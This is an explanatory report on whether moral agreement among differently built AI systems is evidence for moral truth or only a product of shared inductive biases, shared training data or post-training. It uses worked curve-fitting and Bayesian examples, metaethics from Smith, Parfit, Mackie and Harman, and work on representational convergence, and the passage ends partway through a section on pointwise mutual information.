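# Shared inductive biases of deep learning as a rival explanation for agreement in values among AI systems

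## What is being tested, and what an inductive bias is

Today's leading AI systems are all built with deep learning, the training of large neural networks on very large collections of data. When several of these systems think about an ethical question and agree, they may have found a correct answer. Their shared way of learning may also have led them to the same answer regardless of whether it was correct. Every learning method has built-in preferences for some solutions over others, called inductive biases, and systems that share these biases can agree for that reason alone.

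Suppose ten AI systems from ten developers each spend a long time on a disputed moral question, such as whether it is wrong to raise animals for food if the animals live well and die painlessly. Each system looks for arguments and counterexamples, revises its view, and gives a final answer. Nine conclude that it is wrong, and one concludes that it is not. How much should this change anyone's mind about the question?

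People want to run such a test because moral questions have no answer key. In *Can AI do philosophy?*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog estimates a chance of about 60% that people could, at least in principle, create AI systems that answer the big moral questions correctly. One suggestion in the essay is to train different models and look for subjects on which they converge, since models that were finding the truth should converge. Another, from the researcher Carl Shulman, is to train several superintelligent AIs with different "epistemic constitutions" (rules on, for example, how much weight to give to intuitions), find out which do best on questions with checkable answers, and then ask those AIs the moral questions. The result could matter a lot, because Bentham's Bulldog (2026) also argues, in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, that people should hand most high-stakes decisions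 to AIs whose values shift as they reflect.

The forum post *Could we find evidence for moral realism* goes further and counts agreement among differently built AI philosophers as possible evidence for moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. The post acknowledges that the agreement could come from a shared bias or from shared human data, but argues that it should still make us somewhat more confident in moral realism. That seems right, but how much more confident depends on how well the test rules out those other causes, and judging that requires knowing how these systems learn.

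### How a neural network learns

A neural network is a function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes an input, such as a sentence or a picture in numerical form, and computes an output. The architecture is the fixed plan of that computation: how many layers there are, which parts pass numbers to which, and what each part does with them. It determines the set of functions the network could compute, and the weights determine which one it computes. Nearly all large language models use some version of one architecture, the transformer.

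Training starts with initialization, usually a random draw of small values for the weights. The network then makes predictions on training examples, and a loss function turns its errors into a single number, which is lower when the predictions are better. Gradient descent calculates which small change to the weights would lower the loss fastest and takes a step in that direction:

w_new = w_old − η ∇L(w_old)

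Here w is the full list of weights, L is the loss, ∇L is the list of slopes of the loss with respect to each weight, and η is the step size. Developers normally use stochastic gradient descent or a related method, which estimates the slopes from a small random batch of examples, and they repeat the step many times. A procedure like this is called an optimizer.

Language models are trained in two stages. In pretraining, the network learns to predict the next word (strictly, the next fragment of a word) in an enormous body of text, much of it from the internet. In post-training, developers further adjust the same weights so that the model behaves as they want. *Justice After Identity* (2026) mentions the main methods: human demonstrations of good answers, human rankings of competing answers, and constitutional AI, in which the model critiques and revises its own answers according to a written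 set of principles.

During post-training, developers try to influence how a model will answer moral questions. Anthropic, for instance, writes that it wants its model Claude to be "a good, wise, and virtuous agent", including under moral uncertainty and disagreement.

### Two curves through three points

Take a much smaller learning problem. A learner gets three data points: the value is 0 at x = 0, it is 1 at x = 1, and it is 2 at x = 2. The learner has to predict the value at x = 3. Here are two curves that pass exactly through all three points:

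- y = x
- y = x + x(x − 1)(x − 2)

The extra term in the longer formula is zero at x = 0, 1 and 2, so the two curves match at every data point. At x = 3, the straight line predicts 3 and the other curve predicts 9.

Both curves have a loss of zero, so the learner cannot use the data to choose between them. Multiplying the extra term by any number c gives another curve that fits perfectly, and its prediction at x = 3 is 3 + 6c, which can be any number. A fourth data point at x = 3 would fix c, but a longer term that is zero at all four points could then be added, and the prediction at x = 4 could again be any number.

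So the learner's choice must depend on something besides the data. This is its inductive bias, meaning whatever makes it prefer one solution over others that fit its training data equally well. The computer scientist Tom Mitchell gave the classic definition in 1980, which *Deep Learning in Astrophysics* (2025) quotes. He defined bias as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from consistency with the training examples. Bias in this sense is not a defect, because Mitchell also showed that a learner without it can do no better than memorize, and so could not answer the question about x = 3.

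### Where the preferences come from

Inductive bias in deep learning usually comes from the architecture, the optimizer, explicit regularization and initialization. The table below shows what each does in the three-point problem, which is small enough to work through. The architecture row allows only straight lines, while the other rows allow any cubic curve (any weighted sum of 1, x, x² and x³). All four learners fit the data exactly, and the numbers are only illustrative.

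| Source of the preference | What the learner does | x = 1.5 | x = 3 | x = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Can only draw straight lines | 1.50 | 3.00 | 10.0 |
| Optimizer | Runs gradient descent from all-zero weights | 1.55 | 2.14 | −92.9 |
| Explicit regularization | Picks the exact fit with the lowest penalty on higher powers of x | 1.50 | 2.94 | 2.6 |
| Initialization | Runs gradient descent from the weights of the curve that predicts 9 | 1.13 | 9.00 | 730.0 |

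An architecture can work as a hard restriction. The straight-line learner predicts 3 because it cannot express anything else. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) gives convolutional networks as the standard real case. These are image networks whose design makes them respond to a pattern the same way wherever it appears in the picture.

But hard restrictions may explain little about large networks. In 2017, Zhang and colleagues replaced the labels in an image dataset with random ones, and ordinary networks still fitted them almost perfectly. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, take this to mean that the architecture rules out very little. The same networks do well on new images after training on the real labels, so they must favour some of the many functions that fit the training data over others.

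Part of that preference comes from the optimizer. When a model's output is a weighted sum of fixed features, and there are at least as many weights as data points, gradient descent from zero arrives at the perfect fit with the smallest sum of squared weights. A cubic through three points meets these conditions because it has four weights. Gradient descent finds the curve y = (5x + 3x² − x³)/7, which predicts about 2.14 at x = 3. This preference for small weights is called an implicit bias because it is a by-product of the method and not an explicit goal. The theory is much less complete for deep networks, but the survey *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (Vardi, 2022) reports that gradient-based training does seem to prefer solutions that predict well on new data.

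In explicit regularization, the developer deliberately introduces an inductive bias by adding a penalty to the loss so that training avoids certain solutions. The penalty in the table follows an example of Wilson's and is larger for higher powers of x. Here it grows tenfold with each power, which pulls the curve most of the way back to the straight line.

Initialization matters because gradient descent stops when the loss stops falling. If the starting weights already fit the data, training doesn't change them, so the learner in the last row keeps its prediction of 9. Real networks start from random weights, but even these favor some functions over others. According to AISafety.info, many architectures are biased at initialization towards low-frequency functions, which change slowly as the input changes.

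Which solution counts as simplest depends on how simplicity is measured, which makes it difficult to sum up these biases as a preference for simple solutions, as much of the literature does. In the example, the straight line is simplest if "simple" means the fewest terms, but the curve that predicts 2.14 is simplest if it means the smallest weights. Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that the simplicity of an individual model always depends on such a choice of description, and they know of no theorem that links such simplicity by itself to good prediction. Wilson is more optimistic and points to mathematical guarantees for models that fit the data and also compress well. Sterkenburg and colleagues object that those guarantees are tight only when the data happen to suit the preference, which is an assumption about the world.

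The four predictions in the table are fairly close at x = 1.5, in the middle of the data, but differ widely at x = 10. An input like x = 10, which is unlike anything in the training data, is called off-distribution, and the inductive bias largely determines the prediction there. Ten learners that all run gradient descent from zero on these three points will all predict 2.14 at x = 3 and −92.9 at x = 10, even if the true values are 9 and 730. The worry is that the nine AI systems may likewise agree because they share an inductive bias, whether or not their values are correct.

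Wilson also reports that vision transformers have no built-in rule to treat a pattern the same way everywhere in a picture, yet after training they can follow that rule even more closely than convolutional networks do. A tester therefore can't rule out a shared preference just because the systems have different architectures.

### Shared data is a different cause

Agreement can also come from shared training data, which is distinct from shared inductive bias. Suppose someone mismeasured the third point, recording 5 at x = 2, and gave every learner the same faulty data. The three cubic learners would then all predict 5 at x = 2, even though their biases differ. Changing the optimizer would not remove the error, because it is in the data.

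AI systems from different developers learn from much of the same human text. Bentham's Bulldog expects AIs to pick up many human intuitions from it, and notes that current models already agree that pointless intense pain is bad. We don't need deep learning's inductive biases to explain that agreement, because people have written the same thing many times. Inductive bias can have more influence where human writing is sparse or divided, as on the question about farm animals.

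To find out whether the data or the learning method causes the agreement, a tester would vary each while holding the other fixed. The two are harder to separate in language models because post-training starts from the weights that pretraining produced, so the pretraining data affects the initialization for post-training. Two systems built from the same pretrained model therefore share that initialization as well as their pretraining data.

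### What the test has to record

This report calls an AI system a reflector if someone asks it to examine and revise its moral views by reasoning, and then records its conclusions. *Meta-ethics and AI* (2026) describes reflection as testing one's moral judgments against reasons, counterexamples and demands of coherence. A related idea in philosophy is John Rawls's reflective equilibrium, which *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) defines as repeatedly revising principles and judgments about cases until they no longer conflict.

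Moral convergence happens when reflectors with different starting points end with the same or closer moral verdicts. A tester therefore needs the verdicts from both before and after the reflection. If the ten systems ended nine against one, they converged if they began five against five, but if they began nine against one, they already agreed and the reflection may have done nothing.

A confound is a second cause that could produce the observed result and that nobody has ruled out. Shared inductive biases, shared data, similar post-training, and the experimenter can all be confounds here. In *What I learned by making four AIs debate human ethics*, a forum post about an informal version of the test, only one of the four systems brought up economic justice at first. All four endorsed it after the experimenter prompted them, so someone who saw only the final tally would count this as unanimity.

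Researchers who write about "convergence" in AI can mean three different things, and which one they mean affects how to read the evidence.

An **internal representation** is the list of numbers with which a network encodes an input, each recording how strongly one artificial neuron responds. Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026) describes how researchers compare networks by checking whether they place the same inputs close together, for instance "dog" near "cat" and far from "jellyfish". Most rigorous measurements of convergence between models compare their representations. These include the work behind the Platonic representation hypothesis, the idea that AI models are moving towards one shared way of encoding the world.

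When two systems give the same answer to a factual question, such as one about chemistry or history, a tester can look up the correct answer and see whether they agree because they are right or because they share a mistake.

**Moral verdicts** are what the test is about, and they have no answer key. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) gave 500 short moral cases to three leading models, and pairs of models gave the same verdict about 91% of the time on average. The models answered directly, without long reflection, and they overlapped less in the moral principles they cited than in their verdicts. Agreement is less uniform on harder material. *Pull or Not to Pull?* (2025) compared 14 models on 27 moral dilemmas and found distinct ethical patterns for different developers.

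Similar representations do not guarantee similar moral verdicts. Two networks could encode a dilemma in nearly the same way, including who gets hurt and who made a promise, and still give opposite verdicts because post-training taught them to weigh promises differently. They could also reach the same verdict from quite different encodings. A finding that representations grow more alike is therefore not a finding about ethics without a further argument connecting representations to verdicts.

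## Writing down the rival explanations and what each predicts

Philosophers have long argued about whether moral agreement among humans is a sign of truth. The argument that it is, and the main objections to that argument, also apply to reflectors. They show that a tester has to write down the possible explanations of agreement, and where their predictions differ, before running any tests.

### The argument from agreement to moral truth

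Michael Smith's book *The Moral Problem* (1994) connects agreement with moral truth in two ways. One starts from his historical observation that people who argue about morality tend to end up agreeing, for example about workers' rights, women's rights and democracy. According to Hassan's *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence*, Smith thinks the best explanation is that people are converging on "a set of extremely unobvious a priori moral truths". A priori truths are those that people can discover by reasoning alone, as they do in mathematics.

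The other connection concerns what moral facts are. In Smith's book, a state of the world is desirable if everyone would want it once their beliefs and desires had survived all reasoned criticism. Agreement of that kind is part of what makes the moral claim true, and it has to extend to every possible reasoner. Smith (2024), in *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, explains why with an example. If every actual person wanted only as much pleasure in the world as possible, they would all agree, but only because of what they happened to want, and the moral facts would be different in a world where people all wanted something else. Ten reflectors that agree only because they are all deep networks would be in the same position.

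This is a very demanding standard. *The Intellectually Modest Criminal* points out that it seems to require unanimity among fully rational agents, so a claim fails it if even one rational agent dissents. If nine of ten agents conclude on reflection that painless animal farming is wrong, someone would still have to show that the tenth reasoned badly.

That is hard to show without assuming the answer. *Do the desires of rational agents converge?* (Sobel, 1999) argued that Smith had not adequately justified his confidence that they do, and Smith now calls his 1994 book's attempt to vindicate moral facts a failure, because reflective equilibrium can only be as good as the judgments that go into it. He describes two excellent philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon, who each study the other's premises and find grounds to reject them. Shinger ends up a utilitarian, who judges acts by how much good they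 do overall. Shcanlon ends up a contractualist, who looks for principles that nobody could reasonably reject. To say which of them went wrong, we would need to know which premises deserved belief, and that depends on the moral question they were trying to answer. In the book, Smith had tried to exclude reasoners guilty of group-think or intellectual arrogance, but he concedes that he could not define either without presupposing where good reasoners end up. He still believes in moral truth, and now argues for it from what it is to be an agent.

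A shared inductive bias is a sort of group-think, but people who test AI systems can describe it without any moral assumptions, by listing the architecture, the optimizer and the starting weights. They can also change these and run the test again, which nobody can do with human nature.

Derek Parfit made a similar argument in *On What Matters* (2011). His Convergence Claim predicts that people would have similar normative beliefs, or beliefs about what we have reason to want or do, if they knew all the relevant facts, used the same concepts, thought carefully about the arguments, and were free of any distorting influence. Janaway calls this an empirical prediction in *Attitudes to suffering*. Parfit accepts that if it failed, we could not rationally believe that there are any normative truths. A shared inductive bias may well be a distorting influence. If it is, agreement among those who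 share it would not confirm Parfit's claim, because his conditions would not be met.

Testers can also easily abuse the exclusion of distorting influences. Nietzsche often praised suffering, while Parfit thinks suffering is bad in itself and that nearly everyone agrees. According to Janaway, Parfit sets Nietzsche's disagreement aside partly by arguing that Nietzsche reasoned badly because he was under pressure to come to terms with his own suffering. That may be true, but a tester could dismiss the tenth reflector in the same way after seeing its answer, so testers need to fix the rules for excluding a reflector before they see the results.

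Parfit also argued that three rival moral theories agree once each is in its best form. Kantians follow principles that everyone could rationally will, consequentialists follow those that would make things go best, and contractualists follow those that nobody could reasonably reject. Parfit described them as "climbing the same mountain on different sides". *Parfit, Convergence, and Underdetermination* (Baumann, 2018) notes that defenders of all three traditions have complained that Parfit misrepresents their view and that the agreement comes from a hidden preference for one of the other theories. Parfit revised all three theories himself, so their agreement may reflect his own views more than facts about ethics.

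Baumann's own objection is that, even granting the agreement Parfit claims, two theories could give the same verdict on every act and still give incompatible explanations of why acts are right or wrong. Philosophers of science have long used similar cases to argue against realism about scientific theories. Machidon and colleagues found that AI models can also agree more on verdicts than on principles, so a tester should record each reflector's reasons and treat agreement on them as a separate result.

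### Mackie's argument from disagreement

J. L. Mackie argued against moral facts on the grounds that moral views vary enormously and moral disputes are unusually hard to settle. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mackie's Arguments for the Moral Error Theory*, he thought that different ways of life explain this better than a realm of moral facts that some cultures perceive badly. A handout from MIT OpenCourseWare quotes his example that people approve of monogamy because they live monogamously, more than the other way round.

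Mackie's explanation can account for agreement just as well. People who share a way of life would share moral views whether or not the views were true, and AI systems that share a way of learning might do the same.

The philosopher Michael Huemer has replied that sceptics can't have it both ways. If disagreement would be evidence against moral realism, then agreement must be evidence for it. Hassan denies this symmetry because people can come to agree for reasons that have nothing to do with good argument, and most of his examples have a counterpart in AI:

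- In a 1936 experiment by Muzafer Sherif, people in a dark room watched a spot of light and at first reported very different movements. When they had to describe the movements to the group, their reports drew together. Reflectors that read each other's answers could do the same.
- Skilled speakers can win people over with bad arguments. An experimenter's prompts could have a similar effect on reflectors.
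- People may inherit the same culture, which corresponds to shared training data, or be born with the same "innate normative grammar", which corresponds to a shared inductive bias.
- People sometimes need to agree and care little about what they agree on, like a football team choosing the colour of its shirts.

Huemer is right about the direction of the evidence, because if disagreement would count against moral realism, agreement must count in its favour. But the two effects can differ greatly in size. Suppose, for illustration, that agreement has a 90% chance if moral realism is true and an 80% chance if it is false, because agreement has many other causes. Then agreement multiplies the odds of realism by 0.9/0.8, or about 1.1, while disagreement multiplies them by 0.1/0.2, or 0.5. Hassan goes too far in concluding that agreement by itself can't be evidence, but he has identified why it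 can be such weak evidence.

Huemer also replies that moral views have changed in the same direction on many issues and in many countries. He lists slavery, torture, war and women's suffrage, and thinks it would be too much of a coincidence for each change to have its own accidental cause. This is a fair objection to a set of unrelated explanations, but it has less force in the AI case, where one shared bias could push every reflector in the same direction on every question.

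### Why independence matters

Hans Reichenbach set out the underlying logic in *The Direction of Time* (1956). His common cause principle is that if two events occur together more often than chance would produce, and neither causes the other, then something else causes both. If several actors in a company fall ill on the same evening, they probably ate the same bad food. Once we take the common cause C into account, the leftover connection between the events A and B disappears:

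P(A and B | C) = P(A | C) × P(B | C)

The same must hold when C is absent. Suppose two reflectors never communicate, and there is a 50% chance that training has given both of them a certain bias. With the bias, each has a 90% chance of answering "wrong" to a moral question, and without it each has a 10% chance, so each answers "wrong" half the time overall. If their answers were unconnected, both would answer "wrong" 25% of the time. The bias alone raises this to 41% (half of 0.81 plus half of 0.01).

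A tester who follows Reichenbach's principle will look for a common cause, but the principle doesn't identify that cause. A moral truth that both reflectors had discovered could produce the same 41%.

Jean Perrin's argument for the existence of atoms is the best-known case in which agreement did settle a question. In 1913 he compared about a dozen ways of calculating Avogadro's number, the number of molecules in a standard quantity of a substance. The methods relied on phenomena as different as the motion of tiny grains in a liquid, the blue of the sky, and radioactive decay. The results all fell between roughly 6 × 10²³ and 7.5 × 10²³. An error in the theory of grains moving through liquid would not affect a measurement of radioactivity, so a shared mistake was a poor explanation of the match.

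Perrin's methods could also have disagreed over a vast range of numbers. A yes-or-no moral question has only two answers, so two reflectors that answered by tossing coins would agree half the time. With ten reflectors, at least nine would give the same answer about 2% of the time. Chance is a weak explanation of a nine-to-one result, but a tester can make it weaker still by asking for answers with more room for disagreement, such as a ranking of twenty cases. This doesn't help exclude a shared bias, though, which can determine a ranking as easily as a yes or no.

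The philosopher William Wimsatt called a result "robust" when several independent methods support it, and he warned in 1981 that independence is easy to overestimate. He gave the example of a number of mathematical models suggesting that natural selection between groups of animals could rarely have much effect. The models looked different, but they shared simplifying assumptions that made group selection look weak, such as the assumption that migrants from all groups mix in a single pool before forming new ones. Agreement from more models with the same assumption would not have been further evidence. The ten reflectors come from ten developers, but they may be no more independent than those models were.

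### How a moral truth could reach a network

Neither pretraining nor post-training refers to moral truth. If reflectors agree because something is morally true, that truth must somehow affect their conclusions, which could plausibly happen in three ways.

**Human testimony** is the most straightforward. If people have discovered some moral truths and written them down, networks can learn them from the text. The reflectors would then be passing on human evidence, and ten of them trained on much the same text would add little to what the text already contained. They could still be useful, for example by combining the judgments of millions of people, which would cancel out individual errors but not widely shared ones.

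**The observable effects of actions** offer a less direct connection. Training data contain a lot about what happens to people who suffer cruelty or live under unjust laws. Gilbert Harman and Nicholas Sturgeon had a well-known dispute about whether moral facts themselves explain any of this.

Harman's *The Nature of Morality* (1977) opens with the argument that moral facts explain no observations. In Harman's example, a physicist sees a vapour trail in a detector and thinks that a proton has gone by. The proton is part of the best explanation of what the physicist saw. Someone else turns a corner, sees children setting fire to a cat, and immediately judges that it is wrong. To explain that judgment, Harman argues, we need only what the children did and the observer's moral psychology. The actual wrongness of the act adds nothing to the explanation. The argument seems even stronger for a language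 model, because its weights and input are enough to explain any verdict it gives.

Sturgeon replied in *Moral Explanations* (1985) that people cite moral facts as explanations all the time, and often correctly. Hitler's moral depravity helps to explain what he did, and what he did explains why we believe he was depraved. If he had not been depraved, he would not have done those things and we would not believe he was. Harman might answer that we would have the same belief if Hitler had done the same things and they had somehow not been wrong. Sturgeon objects that the acts could not have been just as they were without being wrong. He relies on some moral beliefs to say so, just as a physicist relies on physical theory to see a proton in a trail of vapour.

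Sturgeon's reply may well protect moral explanations in general, but it helps a tester less. Suppose a reflector condemns a farm because the animals are in pain, and withdraws its verdict when the tester changes the description so that they feel none. If pain is what makes the farm wrong, the reflector is responding to a moral fact. But if killing the animals painlessly is also wrong, the reflector has responded just as reliably to the wrong feature. The experiment shows that pain affects the verdict, but to conclude that the reflector is tracking moral truth, the tester must already know how much pain matters. Smith had the same difficulty with Shinger and Shcanlon.

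**Reasoning** wouldn't require moral facts to cause anything we can observe. Huemer thinks people learn moral truths through the same ability that gives them a priori knowledge of mathematics. Numbers don't cause anything, yet a mathematician who reasons well will usually reach the correct answer. Perhaps a reflector could reach correct answers in ethics the same way.

Mathematicians broadly agree on what counts as a proof, but Hassan, developing a contrast that Mackie drew with science, argues that people have no comparable agreement about how to settle moral disputes. They use thought experiments, analogies and appeals to empathy, but disagree about how much weight each deserves. Developers can train a network to reason well in mathematics by rewarding answers that a computer has verified, but they have no such check in ethics. Moral skill would have to come from general reasoning skill,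 and it isn't obvious how much of that carries over to ethics.

The idea of truth-tracking is also hard to apply to basic moral conclusions. A conclusion tracks the truth if a different truth would have led to a different conclusion, but basic moral truths, if there are any, presumably couldn't have been different, just as 7 couldn't have failed to be prime. So nobody can test a single moral verdict by changing the moral truth and seeing whether the verdict changes. A tester can instead ask whether the reflector's way of reasoning gives correct answers across many questions that have different answers. A similar problem comes up in debates about whether evolution's influence discredits human moral beliefs.

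### Four explanations and their predictions

At least four explanations for agreement among reflectors with different starting points are worth writing down in advance. The table lists the changes that should affect each one.

| Explanation | Why the reflectors agree | What should break the agreement | What should leave it in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth-tracking | Good reasoning leads them to the correct answer | Weaker reasoning, or false information about the case | Different architectures, optimizers or training text, if the new systems reason equally well |
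| Shared inductive bias | Their way of learning favours one answer | Learners with different biases | Different text or post-training, if these still leave the question open |
| Shared data or post-training | They learned from the same text, or developers rewarded the same values | Different text, or post-training towards other values | A different architecture or optimizer with the same data |
| Rules for cooperation | Any agents that have to live together would need these rules | Questions about beings that cannot cooperate or retaliate | Different learners and different data, if the question is about dealings between equals |

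The timing of the agreement also helps distinguish the explanations. If shared data or post-training is the whole cause, the reflectors should mostly agree before they begin to reflect. If they disagree at first and converge as they reason, their reasoning is part of the cause. But a shared bias could also steer that reasoning, so late agreement is not enough to show that the reasoning tracks the truth.

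The cooperation explanation is the least familiar of the four, and game theory makes it precise. Suppose two agents meet repeatedly, and each time both choose whether to keep a promise. If both keep it, each gains 3. If both break it, each gains 1. If only one breaks it, that agent gains 5. Let δ be the weight an agent gives the next meeting compared with the present one, and suppose each agent keeps its promises until the other breaks one, after which both always break them. An agent that always keeps its promises gains 3/(1 − δ) in total, and one that breaks them gains 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Keeping them is therefore at least as good whenever δ is 0.5 or higher.

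This calculation does not depend on what the agents want to do with their gains. A charity and a gang of thieves would both have reason to keep promises to their regular partners. If reflectors with very different designs all approve of promise-keeping, they may have recognized a rule that is useful to nearly any agent, whether or not moral realism is true. A realist could reply that such rules are part of morality, so their usefulness does not make them false. Even so, agreement on them gives no reason to prefer the realist's account to the sceptic's.

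The same calculation gives an agent no reason to spare a creature that can neither make promises nor punish anyone for breaking them, such as a farm animal or a person who will be born in a thousand years. If reflectors agree that it is wrong to raise animals for food, the need for cooperation does not explain their agreement very well, so this question is a better test than one about promises. Cooperation could still explain the agreement, since an agent might protect animals to please others who care about them.

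A cooperative rule also differs from an arbitrary convention, such as the colour of a football team's shirts. Any convention works as long as the group shares it, so isolated groups should arrive at different ones. Reflectors that have never been in contact have no reason to settle on the same convention unless they inherited it from common data.

These explanations can be true together. An inductive bias might help networks find moral truths, much as a preference for simple theories may help scientists. To keep the explanations distinct, we use "shared bias" only for cases where the bias would have produced the agreement whether or not the answer was correct.

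### A worked example with invented numbers

Bayes' rule shows how much a result should change our confidence in each explanation. We multiply the explanation's probability before the test (its prior probability) by the chance of the result if that explanation is correct. We then divide by the sum of these products for all the explanations, so that the new probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose, for illustration, that truth-tracking has a prior probability of 0.2, shared bias has 0.5, and the remaining 0.3 is for neither. Agreement is very likely under either explanation and unlikely otherwise.

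| | Prior | Chance of agreement | Prior × chance | After agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth-tracking | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| Shared bias | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.68 |
| Neither | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.05 |

The agreement raised the probability of truth-tracking from 0.2 to about 0.27, but the whole gain came from a fall in the probability of "neither". Shared bias is still two and a half times as probable as truth-tracking, as it was before the test. More agreement of the same kind, from any number of reflectors, cannot change that ratio, because both explanations predict it equally well.

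The tester then repeats the experiment with reflectors that have different inductive biases, and they agree too. The probability of this result is 0.8 if the reflectors are tracking the truth, 0.2 if the earlier agreement came from a shared bias, and 0.1 if neither is the case. Updating the probabilities in the last column of the table gives about 0.61 for truth-tracking, 0.38 for shared bias and 0.01 for neither. Truth-tracking is now the most probable explanation, because this is the first result that it predicts much better than shared bias does.

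This depends heavily on the 0.2. If the new reflectors still share most of the old bias, their chance of agreeing because of it might be 0.6 instead. The same result would then leave truth-tracking at about 0.35 and shared bias at 0.65. The tester therefore needs evidence that the biases differ, and a different architecture is not enough, as vision transformers showed.

The chance of agreement under truth-tracking can also be disputed. Smith notes that some versions of moral realism do not predict convergence at all, and *The Argument From Moral Disagreement* argues that reflective equilibrium probably does not produce it. If ethics is hard, very easy agreement can even count against truth-tracking. Suppose truth-tracking reflectors would agree only 60% of the time, while biased ones would agree 95% of the time. With the original priors, the first round of agreement would then lower the probability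 of truth-tracking from 0.2 to 0.19.

The example has also left out shared data, and including it changes the outcome. Suppose the priors are 0.2 for truth-tracking, 0.3 for shared bias, 0.3 for shared data and 0.2 for none of these. Under shared data, the first agreement has a probability of 0.9, the same as under the other two causes. Agreement in the second experiment, where the tester changed the biases and kept the data, has a probability of 0.8 under shared data. The two results together give about 0.35 for truth-tracking, 0.13 for shared bias and 0.52 for shared data. The second experiment made shared bias less likely, but its result was equally likely under truth-tracking and shared data, so the ratio between those two is still 2 to 3. To separate them, the tester would have to change the data.

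## Measuring how far networks converge

If separately trained networks tend to become similar regardless of what they learn about, agreement in values among AI systems is less surprising, and shared inductive biases become a more plausible explanation for it. The best evidence comes from measurements of networks' internal representations, but it is easy to read too much into them. Part of the similarity that researchers first reported came from how they calculated it, and they still disagree about what similarity remains after correcting for this.

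### The Platonic representation hypothesis

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even when they differ in training data, purpose, or type of input, such as images or text. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows that objects cast on a wall. In this analogy, photographs and sentences are the shadows, and a network trained on enough of them learns what the objects are like.

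In 2015, Lenc and Vedaldi joined the first layers of one image network to the last layers of another, with a small trained layer in between to translate. The combined network worked well, even though one part was trained on images of objects and the other on images of places. The early layers, which detect simple things like edges, were easier to exchange than the later ones. The later layers matter more here because they are closer to the network's answer.

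### Two ways to score similarity

Researchers compare two networks by looking at how each arranges the same set of inputs. They can't compare them neuron by neuron, because the fifth neuron in one network doesn't generally correspond to the fifth neuron in the other.

Centered kernel alignment, or CKA, uses every pair of inputs. For each network, the researcher calculates the inner product of every pair of encodings (multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results). This gives a table of similarities, which the researcher then centers so that each row and column averages zero. If K and L are the centered tables for the two networks, then

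CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² × Σ Lᵢⱼ²)

where the sums run over all pairs of inputs i and j. The score works much like a correlation. It is 1 if the two tables are proportional to each other and 0 if they have nothing in common.

The mutual nearest-neighbour score is based only on each input's closest neighbours, so it leaves out most pairs of inputs. For each input, the researcher finds the k closest inputs in each network and calculates what share of those k inputs is the same in both. The score is the average share over all inputs.

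Here is an invented example with five inputs and k = 2. For simplicity, each network encodes each input as a single number.

| Input | Network A | Network B | Two nearest in A | Two nearest in B | In common |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0 | 4 | cat, wolf | cat, wolf | 2 of 2 |
| Cat | 1 | 5 | dog, wolf | dog, car | 1 of 2 |
| Wolf | 3 | 0 | cat, dog | dog, cat | 2 of 2 |
| Truck | 8 | 12 | car, wolf | car, cat | 1 of 2 |
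| Car | 10 | 9 | truck, wolf | truck, cat | 1 of 2 |

The networks share seven of the ten neighbours, so the score is 0.7. The score would stay the same if network B placed the vehicles a thousand times farther from the animals, as long as each input kept the same two neighbours. CKA would change, because it depends on the sizes of all the similarities.

### The evidence from 2024

Huh and colleagues calculated the nearest-neighbour score for 78 image networks, using 1,000 photographs and k = 10. They also counted how many of 19 standard image tasks each network could solve. Networks that solved many tasks were more similar to each other than networks that solved few.

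Nearly all of these 78 networks learned in similar ways, so the experiment provides little evidence about learners with different inductive biases. Sixty are ResNets, a type of convolutional network. These sixty learned by the same general method and differ mainly in the images they learned from, some of which were artificial. The weak networks may therefore have varied because their data varied.

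The more surprising result comes from comparing language models with image networks. The researchers took 1,024 images from Wikipedia, gave them to the image networks and their captions to the language models, and checked whether each image had the same neighbours as its caption. Language models that were better at predicting text matched the image networks more closely. They also tended to do better on tests of common sense and mathematics. The language models tested, such as BLOOM and LLaMA, were early ones, much weaker than the systems anyone would use as reflectors today.

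The highest score in this comparison was about 0.16, meaning that an image and its caption shared on average 1.6 of their 10 nearest neighbours. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the gap between this score and the maximum of 1 is mostly noise or a sign of major differences. Some of the gap probably arises because captions convey so little, since longer and more detailed captions raised the score.

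The choice of score also mattered. Huh and colleagues first tried CKA, saw only a very weak trend, and switched to a score based on nearest neighbours. Their reason was sensible, since the exact distance a network puts between very different things, such as an orange and Bill Gates, may not matter. They also published the results for other scores. But a tester who is free to choose a score after seeing the results is more likely to find convergence, so it is safer to fix the score in advance.

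### Three proposed causes

Huh and colleagues propose three reasons why training should lead different networks to the same representation. The first is that networks now learn many tasks at once. Every task rules out some representations, so fewer representations are good enough for a hundred tasks than for ten. The second is capacity. A larger network can express more functions, so if there is one best representation, two large networks are more likely to reach it than two small ones. The third is deep networks' tendency to find simple solutions, which Huh and colleagues suggest gets stronger as networks grow.

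The third cause is a shared inductive bias. Even Huh and colleagues, who proposed the Platonic hypothesis, think that part of the convergence may come from how deep networks learn, and there is a proof that in simplified networks the optimizer alone can be enough to produce convergence. Huh and colleagues connect simplicity to reality by supposing that the fundamental laws of nature are simple. That may be right, but it is much less clear that morality is simple. Utilitarians think morality comes down to one principle, and many of their critics think this is their mistake.

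The first cause is also less reassuring in ethics than elsewhere. If a network trained to predict how objects fall has a wrong picture of gravity, its predictions will be wrong and training will correct them. But when a network is trained to predict the next word of an essay about animal farming, training corrects its mistakes about what the writer thinks, not its mistakes about farming itself.

### Why different learners might recover the same statistics

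Huh and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for where the convergence should end. It uses pointwise mutual information, or PMI, which measures how much more often two things occur together than they would by chance:

PMI(a, b) = log [P(a and b) / (P(a) × P(b))]

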